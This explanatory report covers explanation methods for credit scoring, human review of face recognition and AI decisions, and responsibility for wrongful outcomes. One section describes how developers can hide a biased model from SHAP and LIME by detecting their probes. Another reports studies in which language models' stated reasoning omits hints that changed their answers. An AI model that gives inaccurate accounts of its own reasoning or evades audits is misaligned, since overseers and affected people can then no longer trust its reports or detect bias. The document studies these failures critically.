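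Testing which explanation is most faithful to the model doesn't always resolve the disagreement between explanations, because the tests can conflict too. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proved that three common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Our loan example shows how this happens with two of the tests if the lender may name only one reason.

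| Reason named | Fall in score when only this input changes to the approved customer's | Gap to 59 when only this input stays the applicant's |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 15 | 24 |
| Credit use | 22 | 35 |
| History | 20 | 37 |

The first test looks for the largest fall and picks credit use. The second looks for the smallest gap and picks missed payments.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, and that anyone applying it must justify their choice of test by the explanation's purpose. They examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for explaining American credit refusals, which selects the inputs with the largest Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and high credit use add 4 units of risk together but none separately, while late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. The procedure assigns 2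 units each to short history and high credit use, so a notice with two reasons lists only late payments and recent applications. If the record of credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it, even though correcting it would lower the risk more than correcting either listed input.

Reporting the input that would change the score most if corrected does not solve the problem either. A model might add a single penalty when either or both of two inputs are bad. If both are bad, correcting only one does not change the score, so this method would identify neither.

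### The choice of baseline

The uniqueness proof for Shapley values is sometimes taken to mean that they are the one correct explanation. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof applies only once somebody has decided what replaces an absent input. For our loan, that means deciding which approved customer to use as the baseline. The lender would approve all three of these people:

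| Baseline customer | Score | Missed payments | Credit use | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payments, 30% in use, ten years | 20 | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| Two missed payments, 80% in use, ten years | 34 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Three missed payments, 30% in use, one year | 37 | 0 | 22 | 0 |

Using each of the three customers as the baseline produces a different main reason. Shanklin and colleagues argue that American law favours a baseline close to the pass mark. That would rule out the first customer, but the other two still produce different main reasons.

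Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how often the choice of baseline changes the main reason given for a refusal. They trained a model on simulated credit records and explained 400 refusals in each of five runs. They compared each applicant first with a random selection of people who had only just passed, and then with those among them whose records were most similar to the applicant's. The switch changed the main reason for 32% of applicants. Removing the model's errors, by replacing the trained model with the true formula behind the simulated data, changed it for only about 7%.

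In the most extreme case, an applicant had a recent serious late payment and used 53% of their credit limit. When the applicant was compared with the random group, which also used 53% on average, late payments accounted for the entire gap and credit use for none of it. Everyone in the similar group also had late payments, but they used only 27% of their limits, so credit use became the main reason. The records were artificial, and such changes may be more or less common with real lenders. Still, applicants need to know a lender's baseline to interpret the reason it gives.

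### How a biased model can look innocent

The freedom to choose a baseline matters most when the lender has something to hide. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that people usually ask for an explanation when their interests conflict with the provider's, and that the provider can exploit the explanation's ambiguity. Suppose our applicant suspects that the lender penalises short histories to turn away recent immigrants. The lender can use the third customer in the table as its baseline and truthfully report that history contributed nothing.

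SHAP and LIME both run the model on artificial applicants, so a dishonest developer can go further and write a program that detects these applicants and scores them differently. For example, suppose the lender's software gives 59 points to every real applicant with a history under three years and 20 to everyone else. When it detects an artificial mixture, it ignores history and gives 20 points plus 13 for each missed payment. Every mixture with three missed payments then scores 59, and every mixture with none scores 20. The Shapley values are 39 for missed payments and zero for the other two inputs, so the explanation omits the real reason, which is the short history.

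Dylan Slack and colleagues built programs of this kind in 2020. One based its decisions about real defendants on race, and neither LIME nor SHAP reliably revealed this. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, reviewed more than 300 publications and concluded that methods which explain a model from outside cannot certify that it reasons fairly. They regard this limit as permanent because the explanations cannot establish causation without further assumptions.

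Counterfactuals are better evidence that a model is biased than that it is unbiased. The 2017 paper on counterfactuals tested a small neural network that predicted law students' grades from race and earlier marks. Some of the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race, which showed that race affected the grades predicted for them. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, just as the counterfactual "with a three-year history" does not show that credit use was irrelevant in our loan example.

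The deception is easier to catch by checking how real people are treated. In the example, an auditor with records of use would immediately see that the lender refuses every real applicant with a short history, including those who have never missed a payment.

### Models simple enough to read

The lender could avoid all these difficulties by showing the applicant its five rules. Lundberg and Lee write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." The lender's rules show the 18 points for the combination, require no baseline and apply to real applicants exactly as written.

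The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that organisations should use only interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. Her best-known example is a list of three rules, based on age, sex and past offences, that predicted rearrest in Florida about as well as COMPAS.

It is less clear how much accuracy a lender would lose. According to Pratama and Tseng, studies of credit scoring consistently find that combinations of decision trees beat logistic regression, a standard readable method, by a "material but not overwhelming" margin. Their own results suggest that the last increases in complexity bring very little benefit. Combining four tree-based models and a neural network raised the chance of ranking a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer by 1.4 percentage points over the best single model. At the threshold they chose for decisions, the combination caught only six more of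 1,422 defaults than a random forest and reduced the cost of errors by less than 2%. A random forest is itself made of many trees and is hardly readable, so this comparison does not measure how much accuracy a lender would lose with a model like our five rules. But it does show that a better accuracy score can make almost no difference to decisions.

Many banks seem to hold a similar view. Górski cites research in which banks preferred simpler models that were accurate enough, partly because their staff found them easier to work with.

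Readable models have limits too. A model with five hundred rules is hard to follow, even if each rule is clear. Readability also does not make a model fair. The paper on counterfactuals cites an experiment in which restricting a model to inputs that people considered fair slightly increased racial bias and made the model less accurate.

The strongest reply to Rudin concerns images and text. A variable such as "missed payments" is meaningful on its own, but a single pixel or word usually is not, and a short list of rules about pixels does not recognise faces. For such data, the realistic alternative to a complex model is often to use no model at all, so developers have to rely on imperfect explanations.

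Approximate explanations can still be useful for finding faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was 94% accurate on test data. LIME, a method for explaining individual predictions, showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. A developer who sees this can fix the data even if the weight LIME gives each word is not exact.

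Explanations of image models are less dependable as reasons for a decision. Krishna and colleagues found that LIME and a version of SHAP largely agreed about which patches of an image mattered, but two methods that work on single pixels produced almost unrelated rankings. Counterfactuals are also less dependable for images, because a change too small for a person to notice can alter a network's output.

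### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to work out which explanation methods best suit the Act. They rated ten methods, each found in at least ten of 30 recent surveys, from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as whether a method names only inputs that mattered and whether it explains similar cases similarly. A legal expert on the team decided which properties each part of the Act requires, and a formula combined the ratings into a score between 0 and 1.

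For Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions, SHAP came first with 0.80. Anchors, a method that produces short if-then rules, scored 0.68. LIME would get 0.40 by the same formula, mainly because its results are unstable and easy to manipulate.

These scores summarise expert opinion and do not measure anything directly. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the researchers revised all of them after reviewing the literature. Sovrano and colleagues say the scores are only meaningful relative to the other methods and do not prove compliance. They checked that moderate changes to the legal weights left the rankings intact, but the rankings also depend on the ratings. SHAP received 5 out of 5 for faithfulness. If it had received a 3, its total would fall to 0.67 and Anchors would overtake it. The 5 seems generous, given how much SHAP's output depends on the baseline.

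### Describing a decision and justifying it

If Górski is right that people need a legal justification, much of this ranking would be irrelevant. He distinguishes how a decision came about from the reasons that support it. A judge isn't expected to describe which neurons fired during a case, but a judge who relies on an expert witness must do more than report that the expert decided. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a score should meet the same standard by setting out the facts, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument that connects them to the refusal.

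*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) makes the related proposal that software should present its reasons as arguments the other side can attack, since legal reasoning usually involves rules with exceptions and competing precedents.

In our loan example, the lender might justify its decision by claiming that people with high credit use and a short credit history default more often, that it has checked this on its own customers, and that the law allows it to use both facts. The applicant could dispute any of these claims, but a list of Shapley values contains none of them.

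A lender can write a good justification for a decision it made on other grounds, so a justification cannot replace an accurate description. The applicant needs to know that the score depended on credit use and history before they can usefully argue about whether it should have.

### What can be explained about a face match

A face recognition network has no inputs like missed payments, but the police can still explain a good deal about its result. This invented statement describes a comparison between a suspect's photograph and a still from a security camera:

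> The software gave the two photographs a similarity score of 0.66. The police treat 0.64 or more as a possible match. The still was slightly blurred, with 62 pixels between the eyes. In tests on photographs of similar quality, scores in this range were 2,000 times as common for two pictures of one person as for pictures of two strangers. In tests with a list of 10,000 photographs, the software wrongly matched one in 6,000 people at the 0.64 threshold. The rate of wrong matches for women was twice the rate for men.

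The score alone says little. The figure of 2,000 is a likelihood ratio, which turns a score into a measure of the strength of evidence:

likelihood ratio = probability of this score if the pictures show the same person ÷ probability of this score if they show different people

If scores in this range occur in 2% of same-person comparisons and 0.001% of comparisons between strangers, the ratio is 0.02 ÷ 0.00001 = 2,000.

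The odds that the police have the right man depend on the other evidence as well as the factor of 2,000 from the match. Suppose that any of 10,000 men could have committed the crime and that nothing else points to this one. The match then reduces the odds against him from 9,999 to 1 to about 5 to 1, which means there is about a 17% chance that he is the man in the picture. If there were other evidence against him, the same match could make the case very strong.

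The ratio's accuracy depends on the tests used to calculate it. If the laboratory used sharp portraits and the police have a dark, blurred still, 2,000 could be far too high, so the statement has to describe the image. The ratio also assumes that if the suspect is not the person in the image, that person is a stranger to the suspect. For an identical twin the ratio would be close to 1, and for a brother, as in Shaun Thompson's case, it could be much lower than 2,000. An officer or a jury can allow for this if told what the comparison group was.

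### Reasons written by language models

Some developers now use language models, the technology behind chatbots, to turn attributions into sentences that customers can read. Pratama and Tseng tested this with phi-2, a small model from Microsoft. They told it which four inputs mattered most to a decision and whether each had raised or lowered the risk. They instructed it not to include figures and set it to always choose the most probable next word. In the case they audited, the text read well but described three of the four inputs as raising the risk when they had lowered it.

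This case shows that careful instructions are not enough. But it is only one case, and the model was weak by current standards, so it does not give an error rate for the systems a bank would buy today. Pratama and Tseng recommend checking the text afterwards, which is fairly easy here because a program can compare each claim with the list of attributions.

If a lender asks a chatbot to decide a loan application and give reasons, the reasons are also generated text, and they may have little to do with what produced the decision. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A for new questions, but almost never mentioned the pattern when they explained their choice.

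Newer models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out something that influenced the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested this by adding hints to questions and examining cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Developers have since replaced both models, so the exact rates are out of date, but a lender would still need evidence about its own model before treating the reasons it gives as true.

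A lender can test a model's explanation by experiment. If the model's stated reason for refusing an applicant is missed payments, the lender can remove them from the application and rerun it many times, since the answers may vary. It can also change details the explanation did not mention, such as the applicant's name. If a different name turns refusals into approvals, the stated reason was at best incomplete. An explanation that passes these tests may still be incomplete, because the lender can only try the changes it thinks of.

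## Do explanations and human review correct wrong decisions?

Even an accurate explanation leads to a correction only if someone acts on it. Lawmakers hope that the person affected will use it to challenge the decision, or that an official who reads it will notice the software's mistake. Each route needs separate evidence, because the person affected knows facts that are missing from the file, while the official usually knows only what is in it.

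### Can people use an explanation to challenge a decision?

A counterfactual explanation, such as "with a three-year credit history, we would have approved the loan", tells an applicant how to succeed next time. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) examines how far such explanations also help people contest a decision already made. To contest a refusal, the applicant has to show that it was wrong.

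*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that popular explanation methods cannot show that a particular decision was wrong. Suppose a bank refuses a woman who earns £30,000, and the explanation shows that its software would have accepted her if she earned only £28,000. The software has probably misjudged one of the two cases, but the mistake may be the hypothetical approval, in which case the refusal was correct. The paper calls a decision "somewhere contestable" if the model makes at least one error close to the applicant's data. Most models make errors somewhere, so finding one is a reason to examine the decision more closely, but not enough to reverse it.

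The argument for explaining how a model treats similar cases is convincing when the dispute is about the model's judgement, but less so when the data are wrong. A tenant rejected because someone with the same name was evicted needs to know which record to dispute.

People can find errors in their credit records without being told how a scoring model works. The US Federal Trade Commission helped about 1,000 consumers get and read their credit reports, and it reported in 2012 that about one in four found an error that might affect their score. About one in five had a report corrected after disputing it, and about one in 20 moved into a better risk band. However, most people do not have expert help, and the study does not show how many refused borrowers later got a loan.

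A person with good evidence also needs someone to hear it. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) identifies five types of obstacle to challenging a decision, and argues that research and regulation concentrate on the first, not knowing why the decision was made. The others include getting an explanation that one cannot verify, and having evidence that nobody will consider. Many people do not get as far as asking why, because they do not know that a system was used. Most of those arrested in Miami after face recognition searches, for example, never heard about the searches.

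The success rate for appeals does not measure the share of wrong decisions that get corrected. Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 claims, 1,000 of them wrongly. Of those 1,000 people, 300 appeal, as do 200 people whom the agency refused correctly. Reviewers reverse 200 of the wrong refusals and no correct ones. The success rate is 40% (200 of 500), but 80% of the wrong refusals (800 of 1,000) still stand. An agency can discover this only by checking a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

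### Do officials catch more mistakes when they can see the reasons?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Everyone who had the model saw the same predictions. Some also saw the formula behind them, which used either two or eight facts about the apartment.

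People who saw the two-fact formula were much better at guessing what the model would predict, but no better at using its predictions. On ordinary apartments, most people would have done better by accepting the model's figure, and seeing the formula did not make them follow the model more closely.

The researchers also included apartments that the model was bound to misprice. It added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula, including the $350,000, gave estimates closer to the bad prediction than people who could not. The published statistics imply a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation in the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, and about a third in the second, which had 750. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with a model made worse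 estimates than people without one, and among those with a model, the people who saw the formula did worse.

People who saw the formula seem to have done worse because they had too much information. Their disadvantage almost disappeared when a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual. People who saw the formula also corrected the mistakes better in an experiment that made them estimate every price before they saw the model.

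The participants were members of the public paid a small flat fee, and the study used only two apartments to test whether they could catch a large error. An experienced loan officer might do better, but the result still undermines the assumption that anyone who can see how a model works will notice when it fails.

Newer studies have similar findings. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that participants did not read every explanation in detail, although the researchers had assumed they would. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which confidence was low, where human judgement should matter most. Seeing the model's two most likely answers made them much more accurate when the model was right but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy when it was wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people answered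 smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers.

### Professionals and a discriminatory recommendation

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a European Commission Joint Research Centre experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between applicants in 12 pairs, and earned more if a chosen applicant had done well at adding numbers or had repaid a loan. A third decided alone, a third had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" model that favoured men and Germans.

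The researchers warned the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, so a professional could see when being a woman lowered it. This group followed the model as readily as others followed the fair one. Professionals who decided alone slightly favoured women, those with the fair model favoured neither sex, and those with the generic model favoured men. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

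The professionals did not follow either model closely. Even when a model gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Their own preferences mattered as much with a model as without one, so they added their own biases to the generic model's instead of filtering its biases out.

The payments may explain part of this. The generic model predicted performance more accurately than the fair one (about 91% versus 85%), and the study paid the professionals for performance, not for fairness. But employers have the same incentive, and in later interviews participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. Everyone who had a model also saw its reasons, so the study cannot show whether the reasons helped, but it does show that reasons and a warning together were not enough. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded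 from the study that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination".

### How well do people check face matches?

Police forces say that a trained person checks every candidate that face recognition software suggests. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) measured how well people do this. They used Australian passport photographs and software from Cognitec, whose algorithm searched Britain's Police National Database. Participants compared one photograph with eight candidates and said which one, if any, showed the same person.

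| Group | Number of people | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained public and students | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Half of the lists did not contain the right person, so always answering "none of them" would have scored 50%. The passport officers scored less than that, although they checked about 60 such lists a day at work. Years of service made no difference. The specialists missed as many true matches as the others, but picked the wrong person far less often.

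The test was hard. Some of the photographs were about ten years apart, a third showed children, and participants had 18 seconds for each list. Algorithms have also improved greatly since then. But a better algorithm searching a larger database finds closer lookalikes, which makes the reviewer's task harder.

A suggested match also changes how people judge the faces. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, showed volunteers 12 difficult pairs of photographs. Some pairs had a label saying that a computer or another person had already judged them to be the "same person" or "different people". Each labelled pair was marked "same person" for half of the volunteers and "different people" for the other half, so the labels gave no information about the correct answer.

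| Label | Strangers accepted as a match | True matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |

The label might have distracted people from the faces, or it might have changed how much resemblance they required. Howard and colleagues separated the two with a standard measure of the ability to tell cases apart:

d′ = z(true positive rate) − z(false positive rate)

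Here z converts a rate into standard deviations on the normal curve. The value was 1.24 with the label "same person" and 1.38 with "different people", a difference that was not statistically significant. However, volunteers required less resemblance to accept a match when they saw the label "same person". The label had the same effect whether they believed it came from a computer or a person, although they distrusted other people's judgement more.

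In Stewart and Kukucka's *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), 149 members of the public looked for a robber among three candidates, all presumably innocent. Randomly assigned confidence scores changed how similar the faces looked to them, but not whom they picked. Randomly assigned biographical details did affect whom they picked. Of the 84 people who chose someone in that task, 51% chose the man with a supposed record of similar crimes, and 26% chose the man said to have been in prison when the crime happened. The task with confidence scores used White faces and the one with biographical details used Black faces, so the researchers could not tell whether the type of information or the faces caused the difference.

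### Why a person and a good system can do worse than the system alone

Advice from accurate software helps people on average. In Carragher and Hancock's *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching* (2022), it improved participants' accuracy by 0.73 to 1.46 standard deviations, a large effect. Participants were still less accurate than the software alone. They often failed to correct its errors and overruled many of its correct answers.

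*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) found the same with 94 participants and software that was right on about 93% of face pairs. When the advice was wrong, participants did worse than without it. All the wrong advice concerned the same 14 pairs, which may have been hard to match. That probably does not explain the whole effect, because Carragher and Hancock's participants often missed the software's errors even on pairs that people normally judge correctly more than 89% of the time.

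The closest thing to an explanation in this task is the software's similarity score, shown alongside its verdict. In a further experiment by Kokje and colleagues, scores made participants more certain and slightly more accurate, but no better at rejecting wrong advice. Mueller (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low prevalence face identity mismatches*, found a benefit to showing scores, because people who saw only a verdict leaned towards accepting matches and were overconfident about difficult pairs.

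Simple arithmetic explains why review can make results worse. Let e be the software's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and r the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overrules. The error rate after review is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)r

Suppose the software is wrong on 70 of 1,000 pairs. A reviewer who corrects half of those errors but overrules 5% of the correct answers removes 35 errors and adds about 47, leaving 82. To reduce the total, this reviewer would have to overrule fewer than 3.8% of the correct answers, and that limit falls as the software gets more accurate.

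The kind of error matters as well as the total. If a reviewer rejects a true match, police lose a lead, but a false match that gets through can put an innocent person in jail. A police force may reasonably tolerate more rejections of true matches if fewer false matches get through.

### What makes review more than a formality?

These experiments gave reviewers little information that the software didn't already have. In several real cases, new evidence, such as Shaun Thompson's passport photograph or Quran Reid's mole, cleared the person. A reviewer therefore needs evidence beyond the score, and the person affected is often the best source of it.

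Reviewers also need authority they can use in practice. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They asked for clearer advice on when to overrule a model, and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well, which even a conscientious reviewer needs in order to learn.

Reviewers need time, but they may not use it. In another of White and colleagues' experiments, students could spend as long as they liked on each list of faces, but they spent about ten seconds and were wrong more than half the time. A manager who wants careful reviews has to allow time for them in the workload and check that staff carry them out.

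The order of work also matters. Stewart and Kukucka recommend hiding scores and irrelevant biographical details, shuffling the candidates and having a second examiner check the result without knowing the first's answer. Examiners who are shown the score should see it only after recording a judgement, so that any change of mind is visible. A loan officer could likewise read an application before seeing its score.

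Finally, the organisation needs records of how often reviewers overrule the system and how often they are right to do so. The first figure is not enough because, as the formula above shows, a reviewer who overrules 8% of decisions may be making results better or worse. White and colleagues suggest adding known matches to candidate lists during routine work, and Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding faces of people known to be innocent. A bank or benefits agency could similarly insert test cases with a planted error and count how many its reviewers find.

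### Two people under Article 14(5)

Under Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, as enacted in 2024, a deployer of a remote biometric identification system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule is one of the high-risk duties that start on 2 December 2027.

The figures from Howard and colleagues give a rough idea of how much a second reviewer would help. Volunteers who had been told "same person" accepted 25% of the pairs that showed strangers. If two such volunteers judged independently and both had to agree, they would accept about 6% of those pairs. They would also accept only 52% of the true matches, compared with 72% for one volunteer, so a police force would lose some real leads.

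Human reviewers' errors would not be fully independent, because people tend to misidentify the same faces, and the software may have misidentified them for the same reason. Shaun Thompson resembled his brother, and a second officer would have seen the same resemblance.

The strength of the rule depends largely on what "separately" means. If it means only that two people must each sign, the second may see that a colleague has already approved the match, and Howard and colleagues found that a human verdict sways people as much as a computer's. The rule is much stronger if the second person does not know the first one's answer. Both will normally know that the software has suggested a match, and the article does not prevent this.

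"Competence" also needs to be tested, since passport officers with some training and long experience did no better than students. Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government audit that found only 5% of FBI agents who used face recognition had completed training in it.

The largest weakness is that EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. These are the uses in which a false match can lead to arrest or detention.

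### Colorado's definition of meaningful review

Colorado's act defines "meaningful human review" in more detail. The reviewer must have training and authority, consider the primary evidence, and not default to the software's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's purpose and limitations, the kinds of data it uses, and the main factors behind it.

The requirement to consider primary evidence is the best part of this definition. A letting agent who opens the court file may see that an eviction listed in a background report concerns somebody else, which rereading the report would not reveal. The requirement to understand the main factors is less certain to help, because the apartment formula did little to help people spot errors. Reviewers would probably gain more from understanding the factors after looking at the evidence.

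The definition does not mention time, and it does not require the reviewer to be someone other than the original decision-maker or to reach a view before seeing the score. Whether a reviewer "defaulted" to the software becomes clear only over many cases. Deployers must keep records for three years to show that they complied, but the act does not expressly require them to count how often reviewers overrule the system. In a comment published by Contestability, Kerry Thornhill asked the state to require records, made at the time, of what the reviewer actually considered. Such records would help an investigator judge one review, but judging a whole department would require overrule rates and planted test cases.

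### Do review rules shift the blame to staff?

Some critics think that such rules do harm. Experiments suggest that people catch few errors, so a law that puts a person in charge of catching them, they argue, mainly supplies somebody to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The benefits official who approved 1,000 refusals in a day signed all of them, and is therefore easier to blame than the managers who bought the software and set the workload. Those managers can also point to the official as a safeguard when somebody questions the purchase.

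The experiments support much of this argument. They give no reason to think that a reviewer can make up for software that discriminates or has never been tested, so promising human oversight should not excuse an organisation from testing its software.

But removing the reviewer would leave people like Thompson and Reid with nobody to show their evidence to. The European and Colorado rules also make the organisation responsible for giving reviewers enough training and authority. Gaudeul and colleagues similarly conclude from their own discouraging results that organisations should stop relying on individual overseers and build oversight into the whole process, with guidance on when to overrule, feedback to staff and regular checks of outcomes for bias. If most reviewers missed a planted error under such a system, the organisation would look for faults in the procedure and the workload before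 blaming any one reviewer.

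## Who is held responsible when a system is wrong?

The official who signs a wrong decision is the last of several parties who could have prevented it. The developer chose the training data and decided what to test. The deployer chose the product, set the threshold, supplied the records and decided how much time staff would have to check the results. Each can blame another, often with some justification.

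Developers say they only supply a tool. Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications, describes itself in court as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Deployers say they bought a specialist's product and cannot see how it works, and officials say they followed procedure.

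A contract may settle which of two companies is responsible for an error. One supplier of face recognition software to the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, for example, disclaimed all responsibility for misidentifying anyone. But a customer thrown out of a shop never signed that contract, and to get a remedy they need a law under which somebody owed them a duty. The duty usually falls on the company that deployed the system, because it acted on the result.

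### Robert Williams and the Detroit police

After software wrongly matched Robert Williams to footage of a watch thief, Detroit police put his photograph in a lineup. They showed it to a security contractor who had watched the footage but not seen the theft. The contractor picked Williams, and police arrested him in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. He exposed the error by holding the picture of the thief next to his own face.

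The magistrate who approved the arrest could not make that comparison. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the lawsuit alleged that the detective misled the magistrate by leaving facts out of the warrant application, and that the city had no policy on face recognition at the time. Williams sued the city, its police chief and the detective, but not the software's supplier. In June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*), without admitting liability.

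The settlement also changed police rules. Under the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024),

- police may not arrest someone on a match alone, or on a match and a lineup together, without other reliable evidence,
- they need independent evidence against a suspect before they hold a photo lineup, and the officer who runs it must not know who the suspect is,
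- two examiners and a supervisor must approve a lead, and two commanding officers must approve an arrest that follows from it, and
- if prosecutors bring charges, they must receive the search photograph, any edits, and the number of other pictures of the suspect in the database.

It matters how many pictures of a suspect the database holds, because the software may have found only one of them similar to the culprit. If the database holds five recent photographs of him and four did not match, that is evidence in his favour.

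The lineup rules probably matter most. Every known wrongful arrest of this kind in Detroit resulted from a lineup based on a face recognition lead, according to the ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition*. Detroit police told Michigan Public for *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) that they had already introduced a policy requiring three independent approvals after the Williams case. Officers still arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking in 2023, although she was eight months pregnant and the woman in the footage was not. The ACLU of Maryland found that in most known wrongful arrests after a face recognition match, police had received a warning about relying on the match.

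The court can enforce the settlement until June 2028, but only in Detroit. It did not protect the Tennessee woman whom police jailed in 2025 over a bank fraud in North Dakota. Officers arrested her while she was babysitting four children, and she lost her home because she could not pay her bills from jail, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The federation counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. The true number is probably higher, since police often do not tell defendants about a search.

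### Rite Aid

The alerts from Rite Aid's system were not believable when viewed together. In a December 2023 complaint, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the system raised more than 900 alerts for a single photograph in five days, in more than 130 stores from New York to Seattle. It also alleged that staff in the Bronx uploaded another picture in May 2020 that set off more than 1,000 alerts over the next few months, 99% of them around Los Angeles. Rite Aid settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

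Each employee saw only the alerts on their own phone, and Rite Aid kept no accurate record of outcomes. The company told staff not to reveal the software, so customers could hardly complain about it. Reuters made the system public in July 2020, after the company had used it for eight years.

The FTC treated the supplier's disclaimer as a warning that should have prompted Rite Aid to test the software. This is a sensible way to divide responsibility, because a deployer that was warned a product may not work cannot claim to have trusted the maker. But this approach also left the suppliers out of the case.

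The terms that the FTC lists for its settlement with Rite Aid include no compensation for customers. They ban the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and require it to delete the photographs and any algorithms developed from them, and to notify people in writing if a future system flags them. The ban now has little effect because Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025 after a second bankruptcy.

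### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and can reclaim it later. For more than a decade, it treated small mistakes, such as a missing signature or an unpaid contribution, as grounds for reclaiming the whole year's allowance. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. From 2013, officials used a risk model to help choose which claims to check, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

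The model selected people for investigation, but the harshest part of the scandal was the all-or-nothing repayment rule, which people had made and applied. The country's highest administrative court upheld that rule until October 2019. A perfectly fair model would have spread the suffering more evenly without reducing it much.

The parents and a lawyer who represented some of them were the first to see a pattern. The national ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017, and journalists and members of parliament uncovered much of the rest. Parents could not find out what they had supposedly done wrong, and some who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who reviewed a flagged claim were not told why its score was high.

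A parliamentary inquiry called the Dutch childcare benefits affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020. The cabinet resigned the next month, but the prime minister, Mark Rutte, also led the next government. The state promised each victim at least €30,000. By 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and was still assessing their losses. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality, but the fine only moved money from one part of the government to another.

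### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used no machine learning, divided a person's annual income from tax records by the 26 fortnights in a year and compared the result with what the person had reported while claiming benefits. But Australian benefits depend on what someone actually earns in each fortnight.

Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job. For the other half, the student has no earnings and correctly claims A$500 a fortnight. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100.

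average income: 13 × 2,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

supposed overpayment: 13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$5,850

An Australian government scheme wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing money between 2015 and 2019, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). One student who owed nothing had to find old payslips to prove it, because the government had shifted the work of checking onto the people it accused.

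Anyone who saw the calculation could find the fault, and benefit claimants and their lawyers objected from the start of 2017. Members of an appeals tribunal ruled that year that averaging did not prove a debt, but the tribunal did not publish those decisions and the government kept using the method. The government conceded only in November 2019, when a test case reached the Federal Court. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, later found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method would be unlawful without new legislation.

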